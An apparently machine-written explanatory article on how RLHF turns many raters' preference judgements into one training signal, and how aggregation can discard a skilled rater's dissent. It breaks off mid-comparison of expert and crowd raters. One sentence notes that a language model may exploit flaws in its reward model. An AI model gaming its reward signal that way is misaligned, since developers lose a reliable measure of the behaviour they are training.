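# Aggregating human preference ratings for AI training, and whether it loses the judgement of skilled raters

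## How many people's ratings become one training signal

A large language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Its first round of training, on very large collections of text, makes it fluent but also leads it to reproduce the falsehoods and abuse in that text. Developers therefore have people compare the model's answers, then train it further to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

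The people who compare answers are called raters (or annotators or labellers in many papers). A developer may employ dozens or thousands of them, and they often disagree. Training needs one target, so the developer has to combine their judgements using an aggregation rule. Common rules average the ratings, drop those far from the rest, or give some raters more weight. These rules all remove mistakes, but they can also remove the judgement of a rater who noticed something the others missed.

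### From the rater's screen to the trained model

The training signal is built from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a rater's judgement of which is better. For example, two models might each answer a question about whether two common painkillers are safe together, and a rater would choose the better answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built a dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs. Three to five raters judge each pair independently. Each rater scores the pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and justifies the score in a sentence or two.

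Suppose four raters give +2, +1, +1 and −2. Wang and colleagues keep the three closest ratings, average them and round to the nearest whole number. The average of +2, +1 and +1 is 1.33, which rounds to +1, meaning response 2 is slightly better. The −2 has no effect on that label, whether the rater was careless or an expert. If the three closest ratings span more than two points, they drop the pair of responses from the dataset. They publish pairs that round to 0 but don't train on them. In the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 22% of pairs ended at 0 because the raters disagreed.

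The next step usually discards more detail. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the developers still reduced each judgement to a binary signal of which response won. That signal is only relative, so one response to the painkiller question will be marked as preferred even if both are wrong.

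The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so a rater is expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

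Suppose ten raters judge the pair, seven choose A and three choose B, and all ten choices go into training. If this pair's scores could move independently of all others, the best fit would be a score difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, at which the formula gives exactly 0.7. The result is the same whether all ten raters were wavering and happened to split seven to three, or seven would always choose A and three would always choose B, even if those three were the only ones who knew the pharmacology. This is because the formula includes a term for each response but doesn't account for who rated it. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states the underlying assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values.

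Training aggregates raters' preferences even when the developer never merges their ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system that became the template for later ones. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs for each, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. The training formula includes the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not who ranked them. If two contractors with opposite tastes judge similar prompts, the reward model's scores fall somewhere between their preferences.

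In the last stage, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting version, partly because it may otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage, so raters could not supply any judgement the reward model had missed. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores, so it has no term for the rater either.

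### What agreement measures

Developers usually check how often their raters agree before they trust the data. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all A-or-B choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

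κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Take two raters who judge the same 100 preference pairs:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
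| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 35 = 75 of the 100 pairs, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. The agreement expected by chance is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, so κ is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose the two raters sort 100 responses into harmless and harmful, and each marks 90 as harmless. If both mark the same 85 as harmless and the same 5 as harmful, they agree on 90% of the responses. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.44, lower than in the table above. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would correspond to a κ of about 0.45 if its raters chose each position equally often.

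Published kappas vary widely, partly because of how developers filter the ratings before computing them. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their dataset, using a version of kappa that penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. They credit this partly to having first removed outliers and the most disputed pairs. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.24 among people who rated the written reasoning behind forecasts on a five-point scale. That average covers 850 pairs of raters, each with at least 100 items in common. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and a low kappa shows only that raters disagree, which they can do for good or bad reasons.

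### Four parts of a rating

A rating on a numerical scale can be split like this:

rating = shared quality of the item + leniency of the rater + the rater's particular view of this item + momentary error

The split has a long history outside AI. Sibony and Sunstein, presenting *Noise*, the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, illustrate it with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be tougher overall (level noise), and either may be harsher on a bad day (occasion noise). The two may also rank the cases differently, because one is unusually hard on repeat offenders and the other on people who hurt the vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein call this pattern noise, say it is often the largest of the three, and trace it to each judge's values, preferences and tastes. *Noise* treats pattern noise as error because a sentence should not depend on which judge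 gives it.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied the same approach to AI. It found enough noise in the labels of two benchmarks to change the measured performance of people and of systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

When a rater compares the two painkiller answers, leniency cancels out, because a generous rater adds the same amount to both. This is one advantage of preference pairs over scores. Momentary error is harder to isolate, because a single rating mixes it with the rater's particular view. To separate the two, a developer has to show the same rater the same item again, ideally after a gap, and check how consistent the rater's judgement is.

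The remaining term is the rater's particular view, or idiosyncrasy. Suppose raters on the whole would give an answer 5 out of 7. A pharmacist gives it a 2 because the maximum dose it states is dangerous, and another rater gives it a 2 because he hates bulleted lists. The formula records a particular view of −3 for both, although the pharmacist's comes from skill and the other rater's from a quirk. The shared quality of 5 also deserves some suspicion, because it includes any mistake the raters have in common.

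In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) extend the split with a term for the item's difficulty. They tested the model on 500 items from a dataset in which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, and accepted or rejected each one. Acceptance depended heavily on the item (a variance of 0.94 on the model's scale) and on how strict the judge was (1.16). It depended less on the pairing of writer and judge (0.23) and hardly at all on who had written the label (0.02). The pairing effect means that some raters reliably found each other's reasoning acceptable and others did not.

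Four raters are very few for estimates like these. Still, the combination effect is what one would expect if raters hold stable views that only some of their colleagues share. It does not show where those views come from. Chew and colleagues point out that specialists might cluster in one group and novices in another, which would look the same in the data as raters holding different but valid readings. Two raters who share a bad rule of thumb would also produce this pattern.

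A hypothetical example shows the limits of agreement with the majority. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one correct response and one that contains an error, and the majority picks the correct one in 80 pairs. Ana always votes with the majority. Ben disagrees with the majority on exactly the 20 pairs it gets wrong. Carla disagrees with it on 20 pairs it gets right.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Picks the correct response |
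|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 100 |
| Carla | 80 | 60 |

A developer who sees only the middle column would rank Ana first and could not tell Ben from Carla. Showing raters the same pairs again would expose one who clicks at random, but Ben and Carla would probably both repeat their earlier answers, Ben because of a stable skill and Carla because of a stable quirk. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence other than their agreement with other raters, such as a gold label (an answer treated as correct for testing purposes), a later outcome or a good argument. The central problem in aggregating preference ratings is whether any rule can keep Ben's 20 judgements, which are cases of skilled dissent, without also keeping Carla's.

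### What a rater's judgement is for

We can call Ben a better rater than Carla because every pair in the example had a correct answer. Many real pairs don't have one, or don't clearly have one, which makes it less clear what a more skilled rater would be. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely state what their raters' judgements are supposed to contribute, and distinguishes three possibilities.

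Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the main example, InstructGPT, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the system "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A developer who disagrees with such a rater has no reason to defer to them. A skilled rater here is one who judges as the developer would, so Ben's 20 departures would count as errors if the developer shared the majority's mistake. Coyne allows one exception. If the developer wants to track some independent standard, raters should be chosen for their ability to track it.

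Under the evidence model, a rater's judgement is evidence about something the developer does not already know. When the question is factual, such as the correct dose of a medication, a more skilled rater is one whose judgements match the facts more often. One pharmacist can be right when any number of laypeople are wrong, so it makes sense to look for the pharmacist. When raters supply evidence about what a community finds offensive, the standard is the community's actual views. Some people may be unusually good at judging those views, but a doctorate in the subject gives no advantage, and the default method is to use a representative sample.

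In the authority model, raters resemble a small legislature drawn from the public, and their judgements bind the developer because of who the raters are. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot takes a stance on it.

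Calling some raters more skilled at this is contested because the raters' authority rests on being a random or representative selection. A developer who picks or weights them by skill removes that basis, which amounts to giving some citizens extra votes. Coyne, however, thinks that authority and evidence can be combined, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because jurors are drawn at random and because juries tend to get things right. On that view competence still matters, though it is hard to say in advance how far a developer can select for it before the raters lose the authority that comes from random or representative selection.

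The choice of model also determines what disagreement means. Coyne holds that agreement statistics suit the extension model and factual evidence, where agreement suggests that raters are tracking something real, but not models that aim to record a population's views or let its representatives decide. For factual questions, this seems to trust agreement a little too much, since raters can make the same mistake, as the majority did on 20 of the pairs above.

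In practice, one preference pair tends to mix all of this together. A rater who says which painkiller answer is "better" is judging the dose, the tone, the length and perhaps whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, makes a similar complaint about the reward model, which reduces helpfulness, honesty, format and taste to a single number, along with the rater's psychology and culture. Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with different raters and a different aggregation rule for each. He concedes that this takes more computation and that somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. But the pharmacist's objection to the dose could then carry extra weight without the pharmacist's taste in prose also carrying extra weight.

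## Why raters disagree

Developers usually train reward models on the majority's choice, which makes sense if the minority made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of responses on which raters disagreed, and concluded that most disagreements came from raters wanting different things rather than making mistakes. Their evidence supports this for matters such as length and layout, but in a sizeable group of pairs, a response contained an error that only some raters noticed or minded.

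### What split the raters in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues used two existing datasets whose creators had published only merged labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing one response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. The 189 raters came from the online platform Prolific. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The dataset used roughly 1,000 crowd raters in the United States. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They also included pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the published version because the raters disagreed too much.

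One study of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. It found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and defined ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of them then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset into these categories. They agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

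| Class | Category | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
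| Response style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should claim it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | Whether a fault is there, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

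Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Underspecified prompts are another cause. One asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response was a description of a robust and scalable server, while the other was a command prompt ready for input. The refusal categories are much larger in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a dataset that Anthropic collected to make models harmless.

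Zhang and colleagues calculate that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that individual predilections explain most disagreements better than rater error does. This conclusion calls for caution because their list of factors has no category for a rater who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Nearly any two responses differ in length or layout, so a researcher can usually attribute a careless rating plausibly to one of those differences. Careless ratings are also common. In earlier work that Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey in *Beyond Consensus*, raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

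The other reason raters disagree is that some miss a fault in a response, or see it and think it unimportant. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in modular arithmetic, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily be impressed by this. Such disagreements form the errors class, which accounts for a minority of the splits, 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. But differences in knowledge are most likely to show up in these pairs, and a skilled rater's dissent matters most there.

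### Whether reward models register a split

Zhang and colleagues then tested what reward models learn from such data. They trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They kept 500 pairs of responses from each dataset out of training and used the models to score them. Ideally, the two responses in a pair would get scores that are far apart when raters agree and close when they disagree.

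One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged 1-to-5 scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. The average gap was almost as large, at 1.34 points, when each response had a rater who significantly preferred it. It fell to 0.86 points on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

They also used the size of the gap to guess which pairs had split the raters, treating a small gap as a sign of a split. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Random guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority labels reached 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every rater's label instead gave 0.44 and 0.49, so keeping the minority's votes did not help.

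A single score per response still cannot distinguish raters who waver from raters who are firmly divided. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to output a mean and a variance for each response, where a high variance marks a response that divides people. Its AUROC for finding divisive pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. A model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both models are improvements, but a developer who used them to find divisive pairs would still misjudge many. A high variance also doesn't show what raters disagreed about, which could be headings or a dangerous dose.

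Language models used as automatic judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one that declared a winner in 74% of MultiPref's split pairs and 73% of its high-agreement pairs. They also used one of their own models to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In 21 of these, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time.

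### Close calls

Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so their list barely covers close calls. Raters can disagree on these even when they have the same taste and knowledge. For example, two raters might share the same standards and differ only through momentary error. If the Bradley–Terry scores of two responses differ by 2, each rater picks the better one 88% of the time, and the two raters agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of such pairs. If the scores differ by 0.2, each picks the better one 55% of the time, and they agree on only about 50% of pairs.

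Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the difference in quality between two responses strongly influences how much raters agree. They used a dataset in which raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. In one comparison, 22 votes split evenly between two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip. In another, all 22 votes went to the summary that explained the writer's situation clearly. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a person's.

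After discussing the comparisons, the researchers agreed on about 95% of them. This is some evidence against the view that disagreement is mostly taste, because people don't often talk each other out of a preference for short answers. This case may be unusual, since anyone can check a summary against the original post and these researchers shared a purpose. Some of them may also have given way to a persuasive colleague. Still, the figure suggests that raters often disagree because one noticed something another missed, or because they understood the task differently.

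Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree would be a mistake. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on a spread was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was the least accurate. On news summaries, the spread model's scores matched expert ratings of coherence better than the high-agreement model's did (a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.35), but matched expert ratings of factual consistency less well (0.35 against 0.75). The exact figures should be treated with caution because the training sets were so small, but the results suggest that the level of agreement in the data affects which qualities a reward model learns.

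### The item, the rater and the question

The difference in quality between two responses is a property of the item being rated. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked how much disagreement comes from the items, and how much from the form of the question or the choice of raters. They had 33 students on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with two students judging each pair. Each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two responses and marked how much better the winner was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

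Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. This counts against the common belief that comparing responses is easier than scoring them. But the students disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' ratings were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. If some items were hard to judge in themselves, the students should have disagreed about the same ones in both formats. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.1. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

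Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment doesn't fully establish this. The students never judged the same items twice in the same format, so momentary error could also explain why different items looked ambiguous in each format. Each item had two raters, so one careless rating could make it look ambiguous. A student's ratings in the two formats gave the same winner, or the same tie, for 60% of pairs. Two different students agreed about as often (59%) when both were comparing responses. That could mean that the formats measure different things, as Dsouza and Kovatchev think, or that the students were not very consistent.

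They also replaced the students with eight language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, using the probabilities that the models gave to each response. The items on which pairs of models disagreed hardly overlapped with the items that split the students (below 0.07). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a different pattern for text classification. Language models agreed much less with a human rater on texts that had divided two other people, so the text itself seemed to matter a good deal. One likely reason is that those raters had a codebook defining the categories, whereas the students each had to decide what "quality" meant and so could disagree about almost any item, not only the hard ones.

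### What aggregation should do with each cause

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the raters. This is useful for building statistical models of disagreement. For a developer who has to decide how to combine ratings, it also helps to sort the causes by their remedy.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Remove it | The rater answers differently on seeing the item again |
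| Unclear instructions | Repair them and collect new ratings | Raters describe the task in different ways |
| A difference of taste or value | Represent it | Raters see the same features and weigh them differently |
| A difference of knowledge | Follow the better informed | A check of the facts favours one side |

Slips include misreadings, wrong clicks and the effects of fatigue. Averaging over more ratings, the natural way to deal with close calls, also reduces the effect of slips. Finding a particular slip is harder because datasets leave out most of the relevant information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets rarely include anything about the rater's state and don't always identify the rater. The paper proposes that raters' standards shift with their state and with what they have recently seen.

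Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look like a difference of taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of raters who must choose the more "helpful" response. One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each rater may be consistent, so showing them the same items again would not reveal the problem. The developer has to ask them what they thought they were judging. Underspecified prompts can cause the same problem, and there the developer can tell raters whether a good response asks for clarification or covers several readings.

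Efforts to reduce disagreement can go too far, however. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who wanted high agreement on how violent television programmes were. With their detailed definitions, raters agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would have shared.

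Raters still differ in taste and values even when they all understand the task. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) estimated how strongly each rater's judgements of separate qualities predicted that rater's overall preference. The raters often disagreed because they prioritised different qualities, such as narrative clarity or emotional immediacy. For six of the seven raters, the overall preference matched one quality well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, so they were not choosing at random. Seven raters are too few to show how common this is, but the method is useful because it distinguishes raters who notice different things from those who notice the same things but weigh them differently.

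A majority label hides disagreement that comes from differences in what people care about. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains automatic raters to predict how people's ratings will split. Before representing a preference, though, a developer should check that the rater has one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They suggest excluding or downweighting such answers, and treating a preference as genuine if it is stable over time and across wordings.

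A rater who is confidently wrong would pass those tests, so differences of knowledge need a separate remedy. Xu and Jurgens mention that majority voting is a problem for complex tasks on which the true experts may be outnumbered. The better informed raters don't always have credentials. In one study they cite, community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters, and the members presumably knew more about what a phrase means locally. A factual check can settle some of these disagreements, but they are harder to settle when there is nothing to check against, as when researchers disagree about which research proposal is more promising.

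Differences in raters' values are not always easy to distinguish from differences in their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues include a prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, which one response answered and the other rejected. Raters might disagree about whether such discipline harms the animal, which is partly a question of fact, or about how much harm is acceptable, which is a question of values. The developer can't tell which from the raters' choices alone, and so needs their reasons.

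### One pair with all four causes

Suppose a user writes that they have a cold and asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Response 1 says in three plain sentences that most adults can, and that the limit is 4 grams of paracetamol a day, including any in cold remedies. Response 2 is longer and friendlier, with headings and an explanation of how each drug works. It gives the same limit but says that cold remedies don't count towards it. This is dangerous because many cold remedies contain paracetamol and too much can damage the liver.

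The developer asks five raters to choose the more helpful response.

| Rater | Recorded choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, a pharmacist | Response 1 | She noticed the mistake about cold remedies |
| Tom | Response 1 | He preferred Response 2 but clicked the wrong button |
| Mei | Response 2 | She took "helpful" to mean "containing the most information" |
| Paul | Response 2 | He likes headings and a friendly tone |
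| Ada | Response 2 | She believed the advice about cold remedies and found it useful |

Response 2 wins by three votes to two. The dataset contains only the middle column, where Ines's expertise and Tom's slip look the same. If the developer shows everyone the pair again, Tom will probably switch to Response 2 and Ines will probably keep her answer. Correcting Tom's slip would then make the result worse, because Response 2 would win by four to one.

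Next, the developer explains that "helpful" means answering the question without unnecessary material. Mei switches to Response 1, but Response 2 still wins by three to two. More careful raters and clearer instructions have not been enough, because only Ines knows that the advice is wrong.

The developer could then follow Coyne's proposal and ask for separate judgements of accuracy and style. Ines's objection about accuracy is easy to check, and Ada would probably change her mind after reading it. If a check confirms the objection, that should settle the matter even if she doesn't. Paul's preference for headings is legitimate and belongs in the judgement of style, where Ines may well agree with him. If the developer must still reduce the pair to a single label, Response 1 should win, because the user can do without headings but could be seriously harmed by the wrong dose.

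## How expert ratings differ from crowd ratings

To get more raters like Ines, the pharmacist, a developer could hire expert raters, selected for their credentials, training or results on a screening test. Expert raters cost more than crowd raters, so it matters how often the two groups disagree and who is right when they do. Disagreements are easy to count if both groups rate the same material. It is much harder to tell who is right, because most preference pairs have no known right answer to compare the ratings with.

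### Two experts and two crowd raters on each pair

MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues searched for causes of disagreement, has four raters for every pair of responses. Two are ordinary crowd raters, and two are subject experts whom the dataset's creators screened. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared the two groups' labels, which could each be a win for response A, a win for response B or a tie.

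The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so the dataset's creators were clearly wrong to assume that raters within a group don't vary. Because a group of two has no majority when its members disagree, Jha based the main result on the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs (about 265), and on the other 14.4% one group named a winner and the other called a tie.

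The 9.2% is a biased estimate for the whole dataset, because pairs on which the raters within each group agree are probably easier than the rest. Jha therefore calls it a floor, but including the other pairs could lower the figure as well as raise it, depending on which label is assigned when a group's raters disagree.

| Label for a group whose two raters disagree | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
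|---|---|---|
| None (leave the pair out) | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| B if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| A if either chose it, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The 2.5% counts the same 265 or so pairs, but as a share of all 10,461, because a group whose raters disagree no longer counts as preferring either response. The 29.8% is misleading in the other direction. If one expert chose A, the other chose B and both crowd raters chose B, the last rule counts the experts as preferring A. The rule creates that reversal, so it is little evidence of what experts prefer.

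Much of even the 9.2% may be due to chance. If experts and crowd raters were exactly alike, and each rater independently picked the better response 80% of the time, with no ties, two raters would both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. Where the two raters within each group agreed, the groups would pick opposite winners in (2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² = 11% of cases. This comparison is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty and allow ties, but it shows that a reversal rate near 9% can occur without any difference in skill or taste. A better baseline would come from regrouping the same four raters, with one expert and one crowd rater on each side, and counting the reversals again. Jha doesn't report this test.

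There are two other reasons to question how much of the gap comes from expertise. First, Jha also compared ratings on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, by the benchmark's own authors and by experts they had recruited. On the 246 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. These two well-qualified groups differed about as much as experts and crowd raters did in MultiPref, although the tasks and models were different. Second, close calls may explain much of the disagreement. If they caused most of it, disagreement should have been more common when the two models were evenly matched, and it was about 50% whether the models were close or far apart. But the gap between two models is a crude guide to the gap between two particular responses.

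### Different labels, same ranking

Developers also use preference ratings to rank models. Expert and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and the six models on MT-Bench also kept their order whichever group supplied the labels. A ranking depends on each model's average over thousands of comparisons, so the differences can cancel out if experts favour a model more than the crowd does on some pairs and less on others.

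Jha warns against relying much on this cancelling, because it is incomplete. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. In the ranking, most neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points apart, and the top gap in Jha's list was 11.1 points. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would have swapped places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs and reranked the models, at least one model changed position in 28% of cases.

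Neighbouring models are more likely to swap places in a longer ranking because their win rates are closer together. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart. A random shift with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would exceed that gap in a given direction about 20% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the nine neighbouring pairs swaps is about 86%. With twenty models, it is above 99.9%. These estimates assume that the shifts are normally distributed and the swaps are independent, and Jha had only six models on which to check those assumptions. Even so, swaps are surely more likely in public rankings, which often include dozens of models with very similar scores.

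A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it doesn't benefit from the cancelling in the same way. An automatic judge doesn't either when a developer checks it pair by pair against human labels. Jha had three open language models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. On pairs where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three judges. The first judge agreed with the crowd on 54% of these pairs and with the experts on 47%. A developer can therefore report higher agreement with humans by comparing its judge with crowd labels instead of expert labels.

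The effect is small, and it was even smaller on the measure Jha had chosen beforehand, which included every pair. The judges' unreliability matters more, since swapping the order of the responses reversed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts. Jha doesn't know why the judges sided with the crowd, but suggests that the ratings used to train them may have come mostly from crowds. The crowd raters may also have agreed with each other more than the experts did, which would make the crowd's label easier to match. This is a guess, because Jha gives no figure for agreement within the crowd.

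### Where experts may simply have different tastes

None of this shows that the experts were right. They may just have different tastes. If so, a developer building a chatbot for the general public would have no reason to prefer their ratings. Creative writing is useful for examining this objection because trained writers and lay readers can disagree about a story without either group getting a fact wrong.

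*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and crowd judgements of writing. The experts were 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual US qualification in creative writing, and the crowd was 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. Each reader saw two excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, and chose the better written one. An MFA-trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, but readers didn't know which was which.

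The researchers ran the comparison with two kinds of AI text. Three models from 2024 wrote the first kind from the same instructions as the human writers. ChatGPT wrote the second kind after the researchers trained it further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

| Readers | Chose AI text, instructions only | Chose AI text, after training on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | about 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 58% (odds ratio 1.87) |
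| College-educated | about 57% (odds ratio 1.82) | 70% (odds ratio 5.42) |

The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. For example, if raters choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, the odds ratio is (0.58/0.42) / (0.42/0.58), or about 1.9. The same conversion gives the approximate percentages in the first column.

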